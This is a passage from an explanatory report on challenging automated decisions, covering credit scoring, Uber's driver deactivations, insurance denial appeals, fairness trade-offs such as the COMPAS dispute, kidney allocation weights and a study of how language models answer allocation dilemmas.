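This right is weak because it applies only once the score has had consequences. The judges questioned whether it covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A plumber who checks his score before applying for a loan could therefore see a low number and have no right to know how SCHUFA reached it. He can still ask for the data SCHUFA holds on him and correct any errors he recognises. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old model. The criticism in the title seems fair, since a mistake is easiest to fix before anyone has relied on it.

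### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns work rather than credit. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes how Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. If it flagged suspected fraud or a low rating, it deactivated the driver's account, which cut off their income from Uber. Persistently low ratings led to permanent removal.

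In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber plans to appeal. It says that it offers human review and a way to dispute deactivations, and it denies ever having automated permanent ones, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The courts can settle whether Uber automated permanent deactivations. The offer of review may not help Uber much, because even if a reviewer later corrects a mistake, the software still made the original decision, and the driver earns nothing from Uber while waiting.

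An earlier case dealt with the harder problem of human reviewers who do little. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. That October, Uber had to pay drivers 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply with the judgment, plus 4,000 euros for each further day. To avoid such a finding, a company needs evidence that its reviewers change decisions, such as the results of planted test cases.

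### Newer European rights

Since November 20, 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit directive has given borrowers a right that is easier to use than Article 22. It applies whenever automated processing is involved in assessing a borrower's creditworthiness, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out. A bank therefore can't avoid its duties by having an employee sign the refusal. The borrower can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation, give a point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

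Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It also applies when a person made the decision based on the system's output. Article 86 doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed.

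The right in Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for these uses don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until then. Someone with a complaint today would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

### The United Kingdom

On February 5, 2026, the UK loosened its rules on automated decisions but kept the right to challenge them, replacing Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement even when none of the EU's three exceptions applies. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In every case the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, have a human intervene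 and contest the result.

These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If that person was a public official, an older duty may help. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords asked whether a minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer the right question. Courts have applied this test to public decisions ever since. A housing officer may fail the test by signing an AI recommendation to refuse an applicant without finding out what data the AI used or reading a doctor's letter that contradicts the recommendation.

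A court will normally intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. Even then, it usually orders a new decision, which may be another refusal. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police under a related equality duty because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Judges can therefore examine whether an authority asked enough questions about its software without deciding whether the software was right.

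### Credit refusals in the United States

American law gives rejected borrowers a right to reasons, but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and disclose any score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

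These notices help applicants only if the reasons are true, and some of the reasons Earnest gave were allegedly false. A false reason can be worse than none, because an applicant may spend a year paying down a card balance that had nothing to do with the refusal. A lender can check for this by changing the stated factor in a sample of files and recalculating the scores. If the scores barely change, the notices are misleading.

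### Insurance denials

Insured patients in the United States have stronger rights of appeal than borrowers. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable health professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Insurers can use software to help, but they can't end someone's care based only on a forecast of how long similar patients stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege this kind of conduct. Since January 2026, insurers have also had to answer standard requests within seven days instead of 14 and give a specific reason for a denial.

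A California law, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or other qualified professional. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws with similar aims. A signature doesn't show that the clinician read the records, so reviews under these laws need the same checks as any other human review.

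State laws also leave out many people because ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, overrides much state regulation of those plans. It also limits what patients can recover in court. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) discusses law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to avoid this obstacle by regulating the software as a product. Vendors would have to validate it before sale and disclose enough to support patients' appeals. Courts could still strike down such laws as they apply to employers who pay their staff's medical bills directly.

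The WISeR pilot has brought similar disputes to traditional Medicare, which previously required prior authorization for few services. The pilot covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for pain. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural. In February 2026 the clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval first. He returned about a month later for the injection, so one treatment took ten hours of driving. He didn't go back when the clinic wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt.

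Curry did get his injection, so a count of denials would miss the harm caused by the delay. A single case can't show whether the pilot does more good than harm, especially if the pilot also prevents unnecessary procedures. But the pilot's evaluators should measure delays, because delay can harm patients even when their treatment is eventually approved.

### How many people appeal and how many win

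Few people appeal, but those who do often win. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials and won roughly 380,000 of the appeals, at least in part.

The figures below come from KFF and two HHS OIG reports on care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers specialised hospitals. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* gives the appeal rate for those hospitals.

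| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2019 | 7.5% | over 80% |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | about a third | 36% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | about a third | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

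For naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, the share of nursing facility appeals won was 97 percent.

The success rate on appeal, about four in five, overstates how often insurers are wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Out of every 1,000 denials in 2019, about 130 were for care that met Medicare's rules, going by the inspector general's sample. Patients appealed about 75 and won about 60. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of the 130 wrong denials, 70 remained among the 925 that nobody appealed, an error rate of about 8 percent, compared with a success rate of about 80 percent on appeal.

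The Medicare Rights Center reports that insurers reversed only 3 percent of the prior authorization denials in the inspector general's study. If so, at least 100 of the 130 wrong denials in every 1,000 stood. Even if only 8 percent of the denials that nobody appealed in 2024 were wrong, that would be nearly 300,000 mistakes. This calculation is rough because the two sources don't cover exactly the same insurers.

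Some successful appeals probably didn't correct an error. Otherwise, to produce the 2019 figures, patients would have had to appeal 46 percent of wrong denials and under 2 percent of correct ones. That gap seems too large. KFF notes that some first requests may have lacked the required documents, so the insurer could have been right to refuse them at first and to approve them on appeal.

The appeal system itself also affects how many people win. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Only in Medicare Advantage does a case go automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects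 the appeal. HHS OIG has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at their own denials. (The 67 percent covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 2024.)

An organisation that wants to know its error rate should have independent experts examine a random sample of its refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. If the true error rate were 13 percent, a sample of 250 files would usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of it.

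### Explanations that leave nothing to challenge

An explanation can be accurate, satisfy the law and still be useless. For example, a hospital using the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical needs could truthfully have told a Black patient that her score was low because she had few appointments and low medical bills the year before. Those facts were right, so she would have found nothing to correct. The fault was that the algorithm predicted costs, and she couldn't have discovered that from an explanation of her own score.

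SmarterArticles describes several 2026 papers that make this objection. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. These methods typically assign each input a share of the score, or find a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Both describe what the model did, and the description can be as faithful for a model with a bad target as for a good model.

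The objection is much stronger when the rule is bad than when the facts are wrong. The plumber doesn't need to understand credit scoring to notice that he never lived at two of the addresses. Many mistakes are like this, and a short, specific letter is enough to expose them.

To challenge a rule, people need information about everyone it affects, including which groups it refuses most often, how accurate it is for each, and what threshold the organisation chose and why. A regulator, journalist or campaign group could analyse this, though few individuals could. The Uber fine began with a complaint that a French human rights association brought on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and one driver could hardly have shown how the company treated all the others. But the fine came six years after the complaint, so collective challenges don't replace a quick individual appeal.

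An organisation can also test its refusal letters before sending them. It could take 20 old files, put an obvious factual error in each, and write the letters as usual. Volunteers would get each letter with a page of true facts about the applicant, and try to work out what to challenge. If they find the error in only three of the 20 cases, the letters need rewriting, even if the lawyers have approved them.

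## Deciding which value should prevail

An organisation can correct the file, fix a bad proxy target and hear the person affected, and still face a value conflict, in which two defensible moral principles clash. More data won't settle this, so someone has to choose between the principles and should be able to explain the choice to the people who lose by it.

### Why a score can't be fair in every way

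Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and applies it to 1,000 people from each of two groups. Half of group A and 30 percent of group B will reoffend. In each group, 60 percent of the people the score flags reoffend, and it misses 40 percent of the reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend, and the score flags them | 300 | 180 |
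| Won't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Won't reoffend, but the score flags them | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The false positive rate is the percentage of non-reoffenders who are flagged. It is more than twice as high in group A.

No clever design can avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

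FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the group's rate of reoffending, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders who aren't flagged. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. At a PPV of 0.6 there are four false flags for every six correct ones, so multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the false flags, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who don't reoffend. For group A this comes to 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 percent. For group B it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17 percent. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the score produces no false positives.

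The court could equalise the false positive rates by lowering group A's to 17 percent or raising group B's to 40 percent. If the PPV stayed the same, lowering group A's rate would mean missing 371 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 200. Raising group B's rate would mean flagging another 160 people who won't reoffend, which wouldn't help anyone in either group.

A more accurate score narrows the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 percent. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the more general point that accuracy and fairness tend to improve together, although accuracy can still conflict with one particular measure of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify a model as fair, though a model can be approximately fair. A model that passes every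 fairness test on a supplier's list may therefore still fail one that matters for the decision at hand.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 journalists and a software company argued over this conflict, at first without recognising it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted every score above "low" as higher risk.

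| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but labelled higher risk (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested, but labelled low risk (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Labelled higher risk and rearrested (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, cited the bottom row to argue that the label meant much the same for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a response to ProPublica by Anthony Flores and colleagues, argued that ProPublica's statistics were faulty. A decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both ProPublica and Northpointe were right, because they were measuring different things.

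The identity shows that most of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in rearrest rates. In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. If Black defendants had been rearrested at the white rate, with PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 27 percent instead of 45. According to Chouldechova, matching the white false positive rate while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing around 70 percent of Black reoffenders.

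The gap can still cause harm. Suppose a court gave everyone with the higher-risk label a sentence 12 months longer than everyone else's. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Among people who had no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

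Rearrest rates are open to doubt. American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites. If 60 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffended, but the police arrested five in six of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other, the records would show rates of 50 and 30 percent. The court would believe it faced a tragic choice between values, when the problem was that rearrest is a poor proxy for reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court hearings, which courts record whatever the police do.

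### Which measure matters

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks the conflict is mostly an illusion, because nearly all the measures fail as tests of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 50 percent, regardless of which room the person is in.

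Suppose twelve people in one room have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads, and eight have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In a second room, ten people have 60 percent coins and ten have 40 percent coins. A program predicts heads for every coin with a better than even chance of it. If the coins land as the odds predict, there are ten heads in each room, but the false positive rate is 30 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent. The rates differ because the second room's coins are harder to predict, and the program hasn't wronged anybody. Of the 11 measures of fairness Hedden considers, he rules out all but calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood in every group.

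The example shows that unequal error rates alone can't prove unfairness, but it is less clear how much it shows about COMPAS. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects how people's lives go. According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most software also predicts from data on many people, whereas Hedden's program reads a label about one coin. On this view, equal error rates might still be necessary for fairness in some real systems.

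The law professor Deborah Hellman gives a better reason to care about errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how the judge treats him. She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which for COMPAS is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The software leaned towards false alarms for Black defendants and towards missed reoffenders for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as grounds for suspicion, not proof, since the data may be biased or the software may be compounding an older injustice. Her caution is sensible, because the ratios also differ between Hedden's two rooms, at 3 and 1.

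Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, and she would let designers use race to get it. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and a model that doesn't use race will treat it as a sign of risk for both. She argues that American law, which many designers assume forbids using race this way, is less of an obstacle than they think.

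*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) proposes judging automated decisions by how they change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. This helps with COMPAS because the harm of an error depends on what the court does next. If the court jails defendants flagged as high risk, Black defendants who were wrongly flagged have the most to complain about. If it gives them places in a good drug treatment programme instead, white reoffenders have the most to complain about, because the software rated almost half of them low risk and those people would miss out.

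The court can therefore reduce the unfairness without changing the score. Suppose each false flag puts someone in jail for three weeks. In the earlier example, false flags put group A in jail for a total of 600 weeks and group B for 360. If the court replaces jail with text reminders and a lift to the hearing, the false positive rates stay at 40 and 17 percent, but the people wrongly flagged lose very little. Where jail is necessary, the court must still choose between the measures of fairness. A court that jails people because of a flag should be able to justify itself to those it jails needlessly, so the gap in false positive rates deserves more weight than Northpointe gave it.

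### Fixed limits, balancing and proportionality

Philosophers and courts have several methods for settling such value conflicts. The methods differ mainly in how much they let the person deciding weigh the competing values.

The strictest method treats some rights as fixed limits. The organisation writes down what it will never do, rules out any option that crosses those limits, then compares the benefits of the rest. The EU's AI Act, for example, has since February 2025 banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, however accurate it may be. Such a limit protects people whose interests would be outweighed in every comparison. But limits can conflict. A hospital that promises never to reveal a patient's records and never to leave anyone in danger can't keep both promises when a patient threatens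 a named person. An absolute limit also becomes hard to defend when keeping it would lead to many deaths.

Balancing allows either principle to prevail. Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles shape medical ethics, hold that each principle is binding unless it conflicts with a stronger one in the particular case. Suppose software that reads genetic tests finds a dangerous inherited mutation, and the patient refuses to let her doctor warn her sister. Before overriding her refusal, the doctor would ask whether a warning could prevent harm, whether the patient might still be persuaded, and how to reveal as little as possible. The usual objection is that "weighing" may only describe which principle felt more important to that doctor at the time.

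The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification as an alternative, which means narrowing a principle by stating when, how and to whom it applies. "Keep patients' information confidential" might become "keep it confidential unless a relative faces serious harm that a warning could prevent, the patient has refused repeated requests to share it, and the law permits disclosure." The doctor then follows the narrower rule in every case it covers. Critics reply that people can write the answer they already wanted into the rule. A hospital can guard against this by having someone who didn't write the rule apply it to five old cases before adopting it. If the staff reject the result in two of them, the rule needs more work.

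Constitutional courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test, which puts the questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Is there a milder measure that would work as well?
4. Does the benefit justify the harm to the right?

In 2020 a court in The Hague applied similar reasoning to SyRI, software that combined government records to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it struck down the law behind SyRI for failing to balance that aim fairly against privacy, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the software worked.

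The final question attracts the most criticism, because privacy and money saved have no common unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared this weighing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. In practice, answering the third question often makes the final one unnecessary. If reminders would bring as many defendants to court as detention would, nobody has to decide whether preventing missed hearings justifies the loss of liberty. An agency can ask all four questions before it buys software, when the answers are easiest to act on.

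### Fair procedure and personal choice

Sometimes people can't agree on the right answer but can agree on how to reach one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea for insurers and health services that can't pay for everything. They set four conditions. The organisation must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to appeal, and new evidence must be able to change the rule. Someone must make sure the organisation meets the other three conditions.

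England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses new treatments for the health service, publishes draft recommendations with its reasoning, takes comments and hears appeals. An insurer could do the same for the rules in its coverage software. A patient refused a drug could then read why the insurer ranks other treatments above it and challenge that reasoning.

A fair procedure can produce an unjust rule. A committee could publish its reasons and hear every appeal, yet still undervalue disabled patients. The people who run the procedure also decide who counts as fair-minded. The procedure therefore works best within fixed limits that the committee can't override.

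Another approach is to leave the choice to the person affected. The organisation explains the options and their risks, checks that the person understands them, and follows their decision. American kidney patients, for instance, decide with their doctors whether to accept offers of kidneys that are likely to fail sooner, because accepting one can shorten the wait. Software that ranked survival above waiting time for everyone would take that decision away from them.

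This is usually the best method when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, but that is true of few decisions. In the genetic case, the decision affects both the patient and her sister, and they want different things. The person must also have a real choice. A man in jail who can go home today if he agrees to wear a tracking device will probably agree, even if he considers the terms unfair.

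### Sharing out kidneys

Most of these methods are hard to apply to organ allocation because every patient has a strong claim, there aren't enough kidneys, and each transplant affects everyone still waiting. That makes it a good test of another method, which is to ask the public how much each consideration should count.

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Software finds the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants, but often several combinations tie. For example, if one patient could swap with either of two others, one of those two has to miss out, and ordinary software chooses which according to quirks of its code. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried breaking such ties with weights drawn from public judgements.

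The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics that should count in allocating kidneys and four that should not. Age came up most often, with 80 people for using it and 10 against, although the survey had mentioned age as an example. For behaviour that affects health, 53 people were for and 5 against, and for general health, 44 were for and 9 against. The researchers used these three characteristics and dropped the rest, including whether the patient had dependents (18 for, 5 against).

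Next, 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairings. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. A standard statistical model turned the 8,092 answers into a score for each patient, on the assumption that

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = score of i / (score of i + score of j)

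The 30-year-old light drinker without cancer scored 1 by definition. A 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer scored 0.070. Under the model, about 60 percent of people (0.103 / 0.173) would therefore prefer the younger of these two. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

The software then ran twice. The first run found the largest possible number of transplants, and the second looked for the combination with the highest total score among those that reached this number. The scores could therefore never reduce the number of transplants by favouring one preferred patient over two others. Freedman and colleagues imposed this restriction because they had only asked people to choose between one patient and another.

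Tie-breaking had a large effect on which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, both the ordinary and the adapted software matched about 62 percent of patients overall. The ordinary software matched every type of patient at about that rate, but the adapted software matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. They therefore depended on the order in which the public ranked patients rather than on exactly how strongly it favoured some over others.

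Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights on real patients, because their participants may not represent the public and had no expert advice on matters such as how dangerous a skin cancer in remission is. Their work also shows how much the result of such a survey depends on choices made by the people running it. Participants who volunteered that criminal record should count outnumbered those who volunteered that it should not by nine to four. A simple majority rule would have put it in the formula, but the researchers left it out because they took only the three most popular characteristics.

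In *AllotNet*, a model for sharing out humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) raises deeper objections to taking weights from the public. People favour their own group, so the weights can carry their prejudices. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies every condition one would want. Averaging can also produce a rule that nobody holds. If half the public would always choose the younger patient and half the one who has waited longer, a single set of weights might treat a year of age as worth a few months of waiting, which neither half believes. Nowak proposes modelling different moral outlooks separately and leaving the final judgement to a person, but AllotNet has so far been trained only on invented data.

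The weights the public gives to different values are therefore better used as evidence than as the final decision. A transplant committee that plans to put waiting time first, when the public cares most about age, should either change its plan or explain why it is keeping it.

### Models that don't hesitate

Asking a language model would be cheaper than asking 289 people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to dilemmas about allocating kidneys with those of models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Much more capable models have since appeared, so the exact preferences it found are out of date, but its method is still useful for testing newer models.

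The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but differed from them in the hard cases. In one set of 14 choices, which varied the patients' age, drinking and number of dependents, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority. When a model answered the same questions 60 times, between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of its answers differed from its usual choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose.

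The models also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. Dickerson and colleagues presented the models with the eight patients from the earlier kidney study. People generally prioritized youth over light drinking, but would still choose a healthy older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient regardless of other factors, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In a separate set of dilemmas designed to divide opinion, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

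Consistency alone isn't a fault, since a single person asked the same question 60 times might well give the same answer each time. Better evidence of a fault comes from a version that let respondents flip a coin. People chose the coin flip across most of the dilemmas, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

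Training helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. On the remaining decisions, the best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree. All four models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

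Hesitation matters because it shows an institution where its values conflict. A doctor who can't decide between two patients may call a colleague or ask the committee for a rule. A model that answers firmly gives no such signal. VALUEPRISM, the test of medical priorities, found similar firmness in newer models. A hospital can still find some of these conflicts by giving its dilemmas to ten staff members separately and sending any they disagree on to the committee.

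When neither patient has the better claim, a coin flip may also be the right answer, because it gives both an equal chance. Ordinary exchange software doesn't break ties randomly. Its choice depends on quirks of the code, which can favour the same kind of patient every time, so someone has to build in a lottery deliberately.

### Who has the authority to decide

A good argument doesn't give a person the right to impose its conclusion. A loan officer may be correct that the bank undervalues people who are fleeing violence, and still have no authority to spend its money on them. The general question and the individual case usually belong to different people:

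| Field | Who settles the general question | Who decides the individual case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature, within constitutional limits that courts enforce | The judge, within the discretion the law allows |
| Medicine | Professional bodies for standards of care, the national transplant system for organs, the hospital and its committees for local policy | The patient and clinician, with advice from the ethics committee |
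| Finance | The legislature and regulator for customers' rights, the lender's board for how much risk and hardship to accept | Staff, within limits the board sets |

The table doesn't include the software's supplier, but the supplier often decides first which value prevails, through the default settings. In kidney exchanges, according to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights ad hoc, in ways outsiders can't follow. An organisation can look for settings that no responsible body approved by listing every threshold, weight and exclusion in its software, with the name of the body that approved each one. Any threshold without a name should go to the body that ought to have approved it, along with the ratio of moral costs it implies under the threshold formula.

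Democratic authority also has limits. A legislature can decide how many needless detentions to accept for each crime prevented, because voters may reasonably disagree about that. But it shouldn't decide that needless detentions matter less when they fall on one race, and courts exist partly to prevent that. Expert bodies have a narrower claim to authority. Doctors know better than the public how long a transplanted kidney will last, but they aren't trained to decide whether a parent should receive one before a childless patient.

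When a case can't wait for the proper body, the person in charge has to decide. They should decide as narrowly as possible, write down which principle they put first and why, and escalate the question so that the next person doesn't have to decide alone.

### Mercy and equal treatment

The argument against leaving more room for mercy is that it leads judges to treat like cases differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though chance determined who heard which case. They also cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy and become less likely to rule for one person because they have just ruled for another, which is unfair to the second person however kind the judge was to the first.

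Aristotle gave the oldest reply. He argued that laws have to be written in general terms, but some cases will fall outside anything the lawmaker had in mind. Equity means correcting the law in those cases by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. Suppose a welfare agency's software stops the benefits of anyone who misses an interview, and a woman misses hers because she is giving birth. The rule is meant to catch people who don't cooperate. Applying it to her is equal treatment only in form, because she didn't refuse to cooperate.

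Equity in this sense is compatible with equal treatment because the reason for an exception applies to anyone in the same situation. Anyone who misses an interview because she is in labour should keep her benefits, whether or not she complains or the official likes her. Mercy, strictly speaking, goes further and spares someone a consequence that the rule was right to impose. That can be admirable when someone forgives a debt owed to them personally. An official who uses public power to show mercy should be able to say who else would get the same treatment, because mercy that would be extended to nobody else is favouritism.

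Exceptions may be better than none even if they are granted unevenly. Suppose 100 people a year have equally good claims to an exception. Chance sends half to an official who grants 80 percent of these claims and half to one who grants 20 percent, so fifty people get the exception they should and fifty don't. Abolishing exceptions would treat everyone equally by refusing all 100, much as the court could equalise its error rates by wrongly flagging more of group B. The case for abolition is much stronger if whether officials grant a claim depends on race, as judges' departures from the Virginia sentencing tool seem to have done. Before abolishing exceptions, though, the agency could send all 100 claims to one panel that publishes its reasons without names and follows its own earlier decisions.

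An agency that turns its exceptions into rules will still need someone with the power to make new exceptions. In England, the Lord Chancellor could for centuries relieve people of harsh results under the common law. The seventeenth-century scholar John Selden complained that this justice varied with the Chancellor, as if a foot were measured by each Chancellor's own foot. Later judges in the Chancellor's court came to follow precedent, which made their decisions far more predictable. But by the nineteenth century, the court's rules had become almost as rigid as the law they once corrected.

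## Changing or stopping the system and repairing past decisions

An override helps one person. If the reason for it applies to thousands of others, someone also has to change the system.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 that year. Australia's Robodebt software spread annual totals evenly across the year, so it would count her as earning A$500 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and bill her for benefits she was entitled to. An officer would be right to cancel her debt because her earnings varied, but the same reason applies to everyone else with irregular work.

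Correcting individual Robodebt cases did little to change the scheme. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous appeals (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), but the scheme continued until 2019. After several people who had received debt notices died by suicide, officials may have reviewed the individual cases but did not substantively review the system (Osborne, *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*). The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.

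After overriding a decision, staff can check whether the same fault affects other people by writing down the reason without the person's name and searching for other files that it fits. "Someone mistyped her postcode" may fit only one file, while "her income varied" may fit a third of them. Staff should still correct the case in front of them, because changing the system may take months.

### Estimating how many people the system wronged

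Suppose a housing agency's software has refused 40,000 applications for help with rent. The agency picks 200 of these refusals at random, and experienced officers decide each case again from the original documents, without seeing the software's reasons. They find that 30 of the 200, or 15 percent, were wrong.

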